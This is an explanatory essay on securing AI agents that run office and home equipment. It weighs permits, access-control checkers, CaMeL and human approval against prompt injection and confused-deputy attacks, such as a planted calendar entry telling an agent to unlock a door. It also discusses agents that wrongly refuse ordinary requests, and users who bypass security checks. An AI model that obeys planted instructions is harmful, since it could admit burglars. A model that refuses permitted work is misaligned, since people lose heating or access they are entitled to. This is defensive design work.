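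The permit specifies the agent that may use it, the device, the operation, the allowed range of settings and the expiry time. It also includes the version of the home's record that the approval was based on. The adapter rejects a command if its permit is missing, has expired, doesn't cover that command or refers to an outdated record. In the office block, a permit might let one agent unlock the side door for ten seconds before quarter past seven. If the manager cancelled the visit at seven, the record would change and the permit would stop working before its expiry time.

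Zhan and colleagues ran the system on real lights, speakers, a camera and a television. It rejected all five commands with expired or invalid permits and all five based on outdated information, and it rejected no valid ones. It completed four of five ordinary requests; the fifth failed because an agent picked the wrong icon on a phone. Checking a permit took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

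Five trials of each kind show that the mechanism works, but not how reliably. The system controlled no locks, and the researchers assumed that agents might crash but would not act against the household. More importantly, Rupert is a language model. An adapter will refuse a forged permit, but a message that gets Rupert to issue a real one will open the door. For doors and alarms, ordinary software should issue the permits, and agents should only be able to request them.

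### Rules about where a request came from

In mandatory access control, an older idea from operating systems, an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) applies this idea to AI agents in a system called SEAgent. Its first step is to label every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record, for instance, whether it acts on something physical and whether a mistake would be serious. A source of information is labelled either trusted or "unfiltered".

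While the agents work, ordinary software builds a graph of which sources have passed information to which agents, and which agents are calling which tools. Before each call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a smart lock. A household installs a web-search agent from an unknown developer, and that agent secretly asks the household's trusted lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open the door and would do so, which makes it a confused deputy. SEAgent finds the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlock tool and blocks the call, without having to judge whether the message sounded reasonable.

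On AgentDojo, which tests agents on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, attacks succeeded 39% of the time without protection and never with SEAgent. The same researchers wrote the rules and chose the attacks, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The smart-lock case was a single demonstration.

The labels are also too coarse. SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, an unfiltered source, before recording health data or booking an appointment. If the building's maintenance system had a single label, the agent would either keep out booked engineers or trust contractors' notes as much as the manager's approvals, so the notes and approvals would need separate labels.

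SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids. This is convenient but unsuitable for locks, because if a landlord forgets to write a rule about the loading bay, only the model protects it. For doors and alarms, the checker should refuse anything the rules do not expressly permit, which security engineers call default deny.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to prevent untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan at all. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, one that can act but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads such text but cannot act. Suppose the facilities manager asks the agent to give a side-door pass to the engineer named in the heating firm's latest email. CaMeL would handle it like this:

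1. A planning model sees the manager's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program for the task.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the engineer's name, the software gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The software tags that value with its source. Anything calculated from it gets the same tag.
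5. Before each tool call, a rule examines the call, its values and their tags, and allows or blocks it.

The program might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(sender="heating firm")
name = read(email, "engineer's name")
create_pass(person=name, door="side door")
```

The planning model finishes the program before the agent opens the email, so text in the email cannot add a line that switches off the alarm. But it can still change the name the program uses. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a homeowner who asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL followed the right plan but gave access to an attacker who had tampered with the message.

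The tags are meant to deal with this by letting a rule refuse to create a pass for any name that came only from an email, or ask the manager first. Separating planning from reading protects the choice of actions, but the rules have to protect details such as the name on the pass, and for a door those details are most of what matters.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that one agent may include text from an untrusted source in its instructions to another, which then treats that text as a trusted request. The office block would have this weakness if one agent read the emails and another ran the doors. The researchers' improved version sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and it stopped every attack in their tests.

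Some requirements do not fit a rule that looks at one call at a time. A landlord may want every cleaner who switches off the alarm to switch it on again, but no single call breaks that rule. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before it runs. The landlord's requirement would become a formula:

Always(alarm off ⇒ Eventually(alarm on))

Software then searches every route through the program for one that leaves the alarm off. If it finds one, the planning model has to correct the program. The method may reject some safe plans because it considers more routes than the program could take. It also shows only that the plan includes switching the alarm on, so somebody still has to check that the alarm responded.

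### The cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL's security has held up well in later tests, but its usefulness has not. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger loss in performance when they tested five models on an industrial maintenance benchmark, with tasks such as finding the sensors relevant to an overheating chiller. They enabled no rules about data, so the loss came only from planning in advance.

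Agents complete fewer tasks when rules are enforced. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its rules on, because they were so strict that many tasks became impossible. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) also found that CaMeL left most ordinary tasks unfinished. All three papers propose competing designs, and their versions of CaMeL may not have been the best possible, but their results agree closely enough to be believable.

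Cruder rules can have drawbacks too. *CT0* (2026) tested a guard that only looked for fixed patterns in text. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a second language model to review each action. That model receives the user's request and a tidied record of earlier steps, but not the outside text that might contain an injection.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary work |
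|---|---|---|
| Mandatory access control (Ji and colleagues) | 0%, against 39% unprotected | 68% of tool calls correct, against 73% |
| CaMeL without rules (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.2%, against 12.9% | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed |
| CaMeL with rules (*Kairos*) | 0.4% | About 40% of tasks completed |
| CaMeL (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 tasks completed, against 59 for SecureClaw |
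| Fixed text patterns (*CT0*) | 0 of 64, against 16 | 18 of 64 tasks completed under attack, against 42 |
| Second model as reviewer (Ying and colleagues) | 0.65% | 1.45% less than unprotected |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different models, tasks and attacks. Even within a row, the figures for attacks and ordinary work may come from different benchmarks, as they do for Peters-Gill and colleagues and for Ji and colleagues. The reviewing model appears to offer the best trade-off, but Ying and colleagues tested it mainly on standard, hand-written attacks. It is also a model, so it doesn't meet the argument's requirement for a check that cannot be manipulated through text.

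Most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing information that would have changed it. For example, if the engineer's email explained that the side entrance was flooded and he was at the back door, an ordinary agent could ask the manager about the back door, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if the planning model had anticipated the problem. In other cases, one agent could not find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned similar data instead, and the fixed plan continued unchanged.

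The loss is smaller for better models, averaging 13.4 points for the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It may be smaller still in a building, because a strict checker could be applied only to the doors and alarms, leaving the agent free to change its plans while answering emails or adjusting the heating. No published test has measured this for a building.

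### The case for trusting the model

The case for letting the model decide is stronger than it was a year ago. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented no attacks and left more tasks unfinished. If models keep improving, strict checkers could continue to leave tasks unfinished with no visible benefit. The researchers caution that the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks and that a determined attacker would invent others. They are right, but it is hard to justify leaving tenants without heat because of attacks that nobody has managed to carry out.

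Fixed rules cannot cover every situation either. A landlord might require an approved order before any contractor enters. If the ceiling starts leaking at midnight while the manager is on a plane, a checker would refuse to let a plumber in, although a person on the spot would do so. The rule's author may never have considered such an emergency. *AgentDyn* found that several defences that worked acceptably on predictable office tasks lost much of their usefulness on more open-ended ones.

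Rules are also hard to write well. CaMeL's researchers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the rules, and Willison admits that after two decades of security work he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's cloud permissions system. A busy facilities manager is unlikely to do better. Strict controls also tempt people to bypass them. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected Home Assistant's restricted interface for language models when they built their smart-home agent, because it was too limited and excluded administrative tasks. They used a broader interface and chose their own restrictions.

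A model can also notice suspicious behaviour that no rule mentions. If the manager's account asks the agent to unlock every door in the building, one at a time, at three in the morning, each request may be within the rules, but the pattern is alarming. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* refused forged emails and false claims of authority without a specific rule for each. Ying and colleagues found that models can often recognise an injection when asked about it, which is a reason to ask for a separate review.

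These objections show that a checker is a poor substitute for judgement, but not that a model should be able to open a door without one. People can read, test and correct a badly written rule before anything happens, whereas nobody can list in advance the messages that would mislead a model. The midnight leak is a good reason to write an emergency procedure with a person to call. If the agent opened the door for anyone who described a leak, a burglar could get in by describing one.

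The objection about deception is harder to answer, and an example shows why.

### Three requests to unlock the side door

Suppose the landlord of the office block installs a checker between the agent and the door controller. The checker lets the agent open the side door only if the facilities manager has used a registered phone to approve that door, that visitor and that time. Each approval works once, the door stays open for at most ten seconds, and the checker refuses every other request.

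Suppose the manager asks the agent what is happening this evening, and somebody has planted a calendar entry telling the agent to unlock the side door at seven. The model treats the entry as an instruction and calls the unlock tool. The manager is logged in and allowed to open that door, but the checker finds no approval for this particular unlocking. It blocks the call, so the door stays locked even though the model followed the planted instruction.

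The heating engineer arrives for his booked visit, and the manager tells the agent to let him in. The manager's phone shows the door, the visitor and the time, and the manager approves. The checker compares the approval with the agent's call and releases the lock because they match. If the agent had asked for the boiler room by mistake, the call would not have matched the approval and the door would have stayed locked.

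A separate checker may not detect that a manager has been deceived. Suppose a burglar phones the manager, says he is a replacement engineer and describes a dangerous fault in the boiler. The manager believes him and approves the visit on the registered phone. The door, visitor and time all match the approval, so the checker works as designed and lets the burglar in. The manager had the authority to admit an engineer, and nothing in the approval shows that the burglar is not one.

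Even a perfect check of the manager's identity would not change the last result. The landlord could require every contractor to have an order in the maintenance system. This would stop the burglar if no order existed, but it would also stop the manager from admitting a real replacement in a hurry. The burglar could also persuade somebody to create an order.

The model might help here, because it can compare the story with other information. The maintenance system may show no fault on the boiler, or the landlord may have ended the contract with the firm the caller named. The agent could tell the manager this before requesting that the door be opened. But it might also say nothing, or believe the story as readily as the manager did.

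### Using both

The model and the checker are most useful when the model proposes actions or advises against them, and only the checker can permit or refuse them. The checker does not propose actions itself, so a door opens only if the model requests it and the checker permits it.

With this arrangement, a message that deceives the model can at worst cause an action the rules already allow. The landlord can therefore work out the possible damage from the rules, without predicting every message the agent might receive. The model can still object to a strange request that the rules permit. Industry is moving in this direction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft combining hardened prompts and detection tools with FIDES, a system that enforces rules on how information flows.

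Test results suggest that each layer adds protection, although none of the tests involved a lock. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, 1.5% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded, and none did when they added CaMeL. VentureBeat reports that safeguards around the model cut successful browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports a similar drop for Opus 4.5, from 8.0% to 1.4%.

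Requiring approval from both the model and the checker also increases wrongful refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly declines 2% of genuine requests and the checker independently blocks 5%. About 7% of people with a right to enter would then have trouble getting in. Somebody has to help them, but sending every refusal to the manager would make the manager more likely to approve requests carelessly.

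A landlord can test the checker without fooling the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model, and tested its protection by inserting harmful tool calls directly. In ordinary use, the protection reduced task completion by about 8.6 percentage points. A supplier could run the same kind of test in an office block by sending the checker an unapproved command to open each door. If any door opens, there is a fault in the rules or the wiring, however well the model behaves.

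That test would not show whether commands can reach the door controller by another route, or whether the rules still match the leases and contracts. It also would not help when the burglar deceives the manager, because the manager's approval is genuine. To stop that burglar, someone has to doubt the story before the manager taps "approve".

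## What the agent should do when authority is unclear

While somebody checks a doubtful claim, the door has to be either locked or unlocked. Locksmiths and computer scientists both use "fail-safe" for equipment that does the right thing when something goes wrong, but locksmiths mean that the lock opens, and computer scientists mean that the system refuses access.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

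In a power cut, a fail-safe lock unlocks because it needs power to stay locked, while a fail-secure lock stays locked because it needs power to unlock. According to iDigHardware (2022), a website about door hardware, both terms usually describe only the outside of the door. People inside can generally leave in either case, because the handle or push bar on their side works mechanically. Fail-secure locks are much more common on doors that control who comes in, since a fail-safe lock on an outside door would let anyone in during a power cut.

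In computing, the phrase comes from a list of design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, where "fail-safe defaults" meant default deny. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

Default deny also makes gaps in the rules easier to notice, because people the system wrongly keeps out will complain, while a wrongful entry may go unnoticed until something disappears.

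If a landlord asks for a "fail-safe side door", the installer might fit a lock that opens in a power cut, while the programmer might write software that refuses every unfamiliar request. Specifying each direction separately is clearer. The door should always open from inside, but it should open from outside only when a rule permits it.

### Exits that don't depend on the agent

American states and cities base their building rules on model codes such as the International Building Code. According to iDigHardware's summary, people leaving through an ordinary access-controlled door must be able to unlatch it without a key, tool or special knowledge, usually in a single motion. A door that opened only after a conversation with an AI agent would not meet that standard.

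Some electric locks do affect the way out. An electromagnetic lock has no latch for a handle to retract, so it needs extra devices to cut its power when people want to leave (Drake, 2018, *ShortCodes Module 5*). The model codes typically require locks that affect exit to release when the fire alarm sounds, when the power fails, or both. A landlord should connect this release directly to the fire alarm, so that it works even if the agent has crashed or is wrong about what is happening.

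An agent that responds to a fire by holding every door open could help the fire spread. Fire doors have to be closed and latched during a fire to hold back smoke and flames, but they can be unlocked while latched. The doors between a staircase and the office floors are usually fire doors, and people on the stairs may need to get back onto a floor if smoke fills the staircase. The International Building Code therefore requires almost all of these doors to allow re-entry, and locked ones must unlock remotely while staying latched.

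Codes change every few years, jurisdictions often amend them when they adopt them, and other countries have their own. The landlord needs to check the edition that applies to the building before installing the agent, and should not leave the agent to interpret it during a fire.

### When refusing does harm

Default deny, the rule of refusing any command that isn't explicitly authorized, suits computer files better than buildings, where refusing to restart the heating on a freezing night can do real damage. The priority for people who lost their heating in Lviv and Lappeenranta was getting it back.

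A delivery might block the fire exit, and people would then need to leave through a gate the agent normally keeps locked. An agent that accepts fire reports only from registered users would ignore a visitor who smells smoke, although nobody needs the landlord's permission to warn of a fire.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If the side door is already unlocked when the agent starts to doubt the person who asked for it to be unlocked, the building stays open. So the landlord has to choose a safe state for each piece of equipment in advance, and the agent needs a way to decide when a request justifies departing from that state.

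### How sure the agent needs to be

Let *p* be the chance that the person asking has authority. Let *C* be the loss if the agent obeys somebody who lacks it, and *R* the loss if it refuses somebody who has it. On average, obeying costs (1 − *p*)*C* and refusing costs *pR*, so obeying is better only if

(1 − *p*)*C* < *pR*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *R*), and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *R*)

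Here is the result for four requests, with invented losses in dollars:

| Request | Loss from obeying wrongly (*C*) | Loss from refusing wrongly (*R*) | Obey only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock an outside door | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Change a room by one degree | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Raise the fire alarm | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Silence the fire alarm | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 99.8% |

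If someone asks the agent to unlock a door, it needs to be almost certain that the person has authority, because wrongly obeying risks a burglary, while wrongly refusing risks only a wasted visit. If someone asks it to change the heating by one degree, it only needs to think that the person is more likely than not to have authority.

For the two alarm requests, *p* has to mean something slightly different: the chance that the building needs the alarm on, or can do without it. Almost anyone may report a fire, and even a person with full authority over the alarm can be wrong about whether the building is burning, as in the case of the supposed fire inspector.

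The threshold of 0.2% also seems too low. An agent that followed it would empty the building for a report with only a one in 500 chance of being true. After a few false alarms, people would stop leaving their desks, and the alarm would protect them less in a real fire. Including that loss in *C* would raise the threshold, though probably not by enough to justify ignoring someone who says they can see smoke.

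Only the ratio between the two losses affects the result, so the landlord doesn't need exact figures. If a burglary would cost 20,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold for the door rises from 99.5% to 99.75%, which halves the share of impostors that the agent can accept.

Whether a voice check is good enough for this door depends partly on whether impostors use cloned voices. In the earlier example of 1,000 spoken requests, 99.98% of the people who passed were genuine when impostors used their own voices. With cloned voices, the figure fell to 99.49%, just short of the threshold. Neither figure accounts for whether the genuine speakers had authority over the door.

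The rule is for cases where the agent is unsure whether a caller has authority, and it cannot be used to grant authority. If the agent knows that a tenant's employee has no authority over the boiler room, *p* is zero and the agent should refuse, however inconvenient that is for the employee. The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. The tenant might lose laptops while the contractor loses an hour, and the tenant never agreed to that trade, so it would be wrong for an agent to recalculate the losses for each caller.

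 The landlord should set the thresholds in advance, after asking the tenants, and decide what evidence is enough to meet each one.

### Asking somebody first

The agent can also ask a person to confirm the request, which causes some delay and takes some of that person's attention. Suppose we count this as a loss of 5, and the person's answer is always right. If the agent is 90% sure that the man at the side door has authority, the expected loss is 1,000 from obeying, 45 from refusing and 5 from asking. With these figures, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever *p*, the probability that he has authority, is between 10% and 99.95%.

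For a one-degree change, asking is never worthwhile. Even when the agent is completely unsure, the average loss from guessing is 2.50, half the loss from interrupting the facilities manager. The agent should make the change and reverse it if somebody objects.

In a fire, asking can do almost as much harm as refusing, because it takes up time people need to get out. Somebody should raise the alarm first and investigate afterwards.

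These calculations assume that whoever confirms the request pays attention and knows the answer. But a burglar may deceive the manager, or the manager may approve the request without reading it.

### Stories that make refusal look costly

The main objection to the threshold rule is that an impostor can lower the threshold by inventing an emergency. Suppose the man at the side door says that water from a burst pipe is pouring through the ceiling. If refusing a real engineer would now cost 20,000 instead of 50, the threshold for opening the door falls from 99.5% to 33%. The agent was already 90% sure that he was genuine, so it opens the door, even though he has proved neither his identity nor the leak.

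The agent should also consider who tells such stories. Suppose 5% of genuine engineers report a burst pipe, compared with 60% of impostors, who know that the story works. The report then lowers the odds that the person is genuine from 9:1 to 0.75:1, a probability of about 43%. This is still above 33%, so the agent would open the door anyway.

Evidence that the caller didn't supply can settle whether he is genuine. Suppose a leak sensor fails to go off in 5% of real bursts and 95% of invented ones. If it hasn't gone off now, the chance that the caller is genuine falls to about 4%, and the agent should keep the door locked and call the manager. But in many buildings, a real leak can start where there is no sensor.

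A better approach is to make refusal less dangerous before anyone calls. People should be able to leave by pushing a bar and raise the fire alarm at a call point on the wall. A simple thermostat, separate from the agent, can turn on the heating when the boiler room approaches freezing, and an automatic valve can shut off the water when it detects a leak. The fire service should have its own way in. If all of these work, the agent can refuse a doubtful request without risking a disaster, and it has much less reason to open the door when a caller tells it a frightening story.

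Some emergencies require letting people in, not just adjusting a thermostat or valve. For example, an ambulance crew may need to reach somebody who has collapsed in a locked office. The landlord could agree a procedure in advance, such as having the agent call the ambulance service on a known number and open the door if the service confirms that it sent the crew. A neighbour or security guard with a key would be a useful backup. An impostor may still find a story that the procedure doesn't cover, so the agent should pass such cases to a person instead of making an exception.

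### Official guidance on AI and physical equipment

The most relevant official advice also recommends keeping safety functions independent of AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, developed it with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, and published it in December 2025. This voluntary guidance covers the use of AI with operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. But its definition of operational technology includes building management systems, fire control systems and physical access control, so most of the advice applies to an office block too.

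The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies use "safety" to mean protection from physical harm, as distinct from security. The advice therefore clearly covers whether to silence a fire alarm or release an exit, but it may not cover whether to let in a contractor, which is mainly a security question even though a wrong answer could put somebody in danger. For that kind of decision, the more useful recommendation is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

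They also recommend several precautions that suit an embedded agent:

- Operators should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails.
- They should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens.
- Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines.
- Staff should practise running the equipment without it, since they may otherwise lose the skill.

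Other parts of the guidance fit building agents less well. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the equipment's network without giving the AI a permanent way in, and they describe language models as typically working on business tasks, possibly with exported data. An agent that opens doors needs a connection for sending commands back, though a landlord can restrict that connection to requests that go through the policy checker. The guidance concentrates on reliability, data and oversight, and offers much less help with deciding which of several people may command the AI.

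### What Google, Amazon and Apple allow

Makers of household assistants already treat unlocking a door differently from turning on a light. In 2016, Alexa could not unlock August's smart locks. August's chief executive, Jason Johnson, told Fortune (2016) that Apple's Siri could unlock them because it was tied to an individual, whereas Alexa was not.

Amazon later relied on a spoken code. When Schlage locks gained voice unlocking in 2018, it was off by default, and owners had to log in to the Alexa app and create a PIN to enable it. Three wrong attempts disabled it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Alexa Voice Unlocking Skill Comes to Schlage Smart Locks*. Three guesses at a random four-digit PIN would succeed 0.03% of the time. But a resident who forgets the PIN can also disable the feature with three wrong attempts, so the household needs another way in.

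The current rules are similar. According to documentation Amazon updated in September 2026, unlocking is off until the user enables it in the app. Ring, Amazon's home security company, asks owners for their account password when they set up voice unlocking for compatible locks. Alexa then asks for a spoken code each time, and the Ring app records the event. Johnson's concern from 2016 still applies, because a shared code doesn't identify the person making the request.

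Amazon has comparable rules for alarms. Users must opt in before they can switch off a security system by voice, and must give a code each time they do. Amazon describes no code for switching the system on, which makes sense because switching it on by mistake usually does less harm. Users must switch the system off before changing it from "away" to "night". Otherwise, someone without the code might be able to choose a less protective setting.

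Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires an authentication confidence level of at least 400, or a PIN that the car's maker manages, before Alexa can unlock a vehicle remotely. The number is a level on Amazon's own scale, not a probability, but the requirement follows the same principle as the threshold rule, that a riskier action needs stronger evidence.

Apple relies more on the phone, which gives the system evidence other than a voice. According to Apple's *Control your home with Siri*, users must unlock their device before Siri will unlock a door. According to *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, HomePod users must set up voice recognition to control secure accessories, and the speaker may send some requests to the user's iPhone for authentication.

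Google has been stricter with Gemini, at least on phones and watches. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a thread on Google's support forum, a user complained that they could no longer open a garage door by voice from a watch. By August 2025, a Google support specialist had replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, including unlocking doors, and suggested using the Google Home app or the older Google Assistant instead. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, another user described the same restriction in his car. Google's release notes from late April to early June 2026 list no change to this restriction, but Google may have changed it since, and its smart speakers may have different rules.

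A complete ban is easy to enforce, even when someone tries to persuade the agent to make an exception. It suits a house where the owner can use an app or a key, but an office block's agent would be much less useful if it could never open a door for a contractor.

### People who approve too much

Most of these safeguards depend on a person entering a code or approving a request, and people get tired of doing so. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators, add to their mental load and lead to further mistakes. In an example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, they require false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for staff to act on them. They also advise operators to compare the number of false and real alarms. At Honeywell's trial site, staff would have had good reason to expect the next security alarm to be false.

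Users of household products complain about repeated checks and look for ways around them. In December 2025, a user frustrated at having to unlock an iPhone for every garage request asked about using dummy switches or automations instead (*How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry*, 2025). Another user, ElPell, went back to the older Google Assistant. A strict rule led a third, Joe, to try a feature that unlocks his door when his phone comes near, instead of using a PIN. He found it unreliable, and it may well be less secure than the PIN.

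These three people were annoyed enough to post on a forum, so their posts don't show how common such workarounds are. Landlords most need to know how often a tired facilities manager would approve a false request to open a door, and none of this evidence measures that.

The earlier calculation shows how good the manager has to be. Suppose again that the agent is 90% sure of the man at the side door, and let *m* be the share of impostors that the manager approves. Asking now costs

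5 + 0.1 × *m* × 10,000 = 5 + 1,000*m*

Refusing carries a loss of 45, so asking is better only if *m* is below 4%. If the manager approves one impostor in ten (*m* = 10%), asking for confirmation is worse than refusing, even though it looks like an extra safeguard.

A landlord could test how often the manager approves false requests by occasionally sending one, as companies do with fake phishing emails. But the manager would have to pass about 75 tests without a mistake before the landlord could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 4%, and that many tests would also be tiring. Reducing the number of times the agent asks for approval is probably more practical. The manager can approve a booking in the afternoon, when there is time to check it, and the agent needs to ask again only if something differs from the booking.

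When the agent asks the manager to approve a request, it should point out what is unusual, such as "no fault recorded on the boiler", instead of just asking for a yes or no. If the manager doesn't answer, the agent should refuse any request involving doors. It should also limit how often the same caller can trigger these prompts, so that an impostor can't wear the manager down.

Frequent wrongful refusals also cause problems, because people are likely to respond by pushing for wider permissions or finding another way to do what they want. In May 2026, Google reported that it had reduced how often Gemini mistakenly claimed it couldn't do something it could, such as controlling lights.

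### Defaults for doors, alarms and heating

For the invented office block, the defaults might look like this:

| Equipment | While authority is unclear | What the agent may still do | Whom it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outside doors | Locked from outside, free to open from inside | Take a message from the caller | Facilities manager |
| A tenant's office door | Locked from outside, free to open from inside | Pass the request on | The tenant |
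| Access lists and unlock schedules | Unchanged | Draft a change for approval | Facilities manager, or the landlord if the change concerns the manager |
| Intruder alarm | On, if the schedule says so | Report what set it off | Facilities manager, then the alarm company |
| Fire alarm | Working, and sounding if triggered | Pass on any report of fire immediately | Fire service and facilities manager |
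| Heating | On its schedule, with separate frost protection | Change one room by up to two degrees for two hours | Facilities manager, for anything more |

An agent that controls doors can often reduce the possible loss by doing less than the caller asks. If the building has a lobby with a second locked door, letting somebody wait there might risk 500 instead of 10,000, which lowers the threshold from 99.5% to about 91%. The threshold would be lower still on a freezing night, when leaving a genuine visitor outside could do real harm. The landlord should decide beforehand whether to allow this, because some lobbies contain post, parcels or a lift to every floor.

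The agent can relock a door after ten seconds, but it can't remove somebody who has already walked in, so it should tell the manager immediately if it learns that it opened the door for the wrong person. Locking a door is usually safer, but the agent should still check with somebody if doing so would shut out a person who belongs inside.

Apple's guest access is a reasonable model for changes to access lists. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a homeowner can let a guest use chosen doors, locks and security devices on particular dates or at particular times, but only locally. A contractor's access should have similar limits.

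If the agent can't tell whether a cleaner may switch off the intruder alarm, it should leave the alarm on and call the manager. The cleaner may have to wait and may set off the alarm by accident, but switching it off for an impostor would leave the offices unprotected all night. When someone switches on the alarm while a window is open, Amazon's system can offer to turn it on without that window's sensor. An office agent that does this should tell the manager which part of the building is unprotected.

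The agent should not silence the fire alarm for anyone. If a visitor reports smoke, it should tell them to use the nearest call point and leave, and pass the report to the fire service and the manager at the same time. It does not need to verify who the visitor is. If the landlord wants people to be able to raise the alarm from the intercom, a button wired to the alarm panel would be more reliable than a language model interpreting what they say.

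Small, temporary heating changes need little proof of authority, but the limit on their size should apply to the total change, not to each request. Otherwise, somebody could ask for two degrees five times and get ten. The limit should also be tighter where temperature matters more, such as in a server room or a room where somebody is ill.

The agent should log every request for this equipment, including the channel it came through and who approved it. Apple makes names optional in a home's activity history, which is sensible for a family, but an office needs names in its door and alarm logs to investigate a theft.

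Each person the agent may ask needs a time limit for replying and a deputy, since that person may be asleep or on a plane. If the manager's own account is in doubt, the agent should ask the landlord instead.

The agent should tell callers plainly that it can't open the door yet and has asked somebody. It should not tell them which checks they failed, because an impostor could use that information to prepare a better story. A genuine engineer can call his own office, which can contact the landlord.

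Suppose the agent receives a message on a January evening that a contractor is outside, and nobody answers when it tries to confirm this. It finds no booking, and the boiler room is at 14°C. The agent keeps the side door locked, tells the man that it is still trying to reach the manager, and records the visit. If he really is the heating engineer, he goes home annoyed and the landlord pays for a second call-out. If the temperature falls during the night, a separate thermostat turns on the heating. If the boiler has failed and won't start, the agent alerts everyone on the landlord's emergency list so that one of them can come and let the engineer in.
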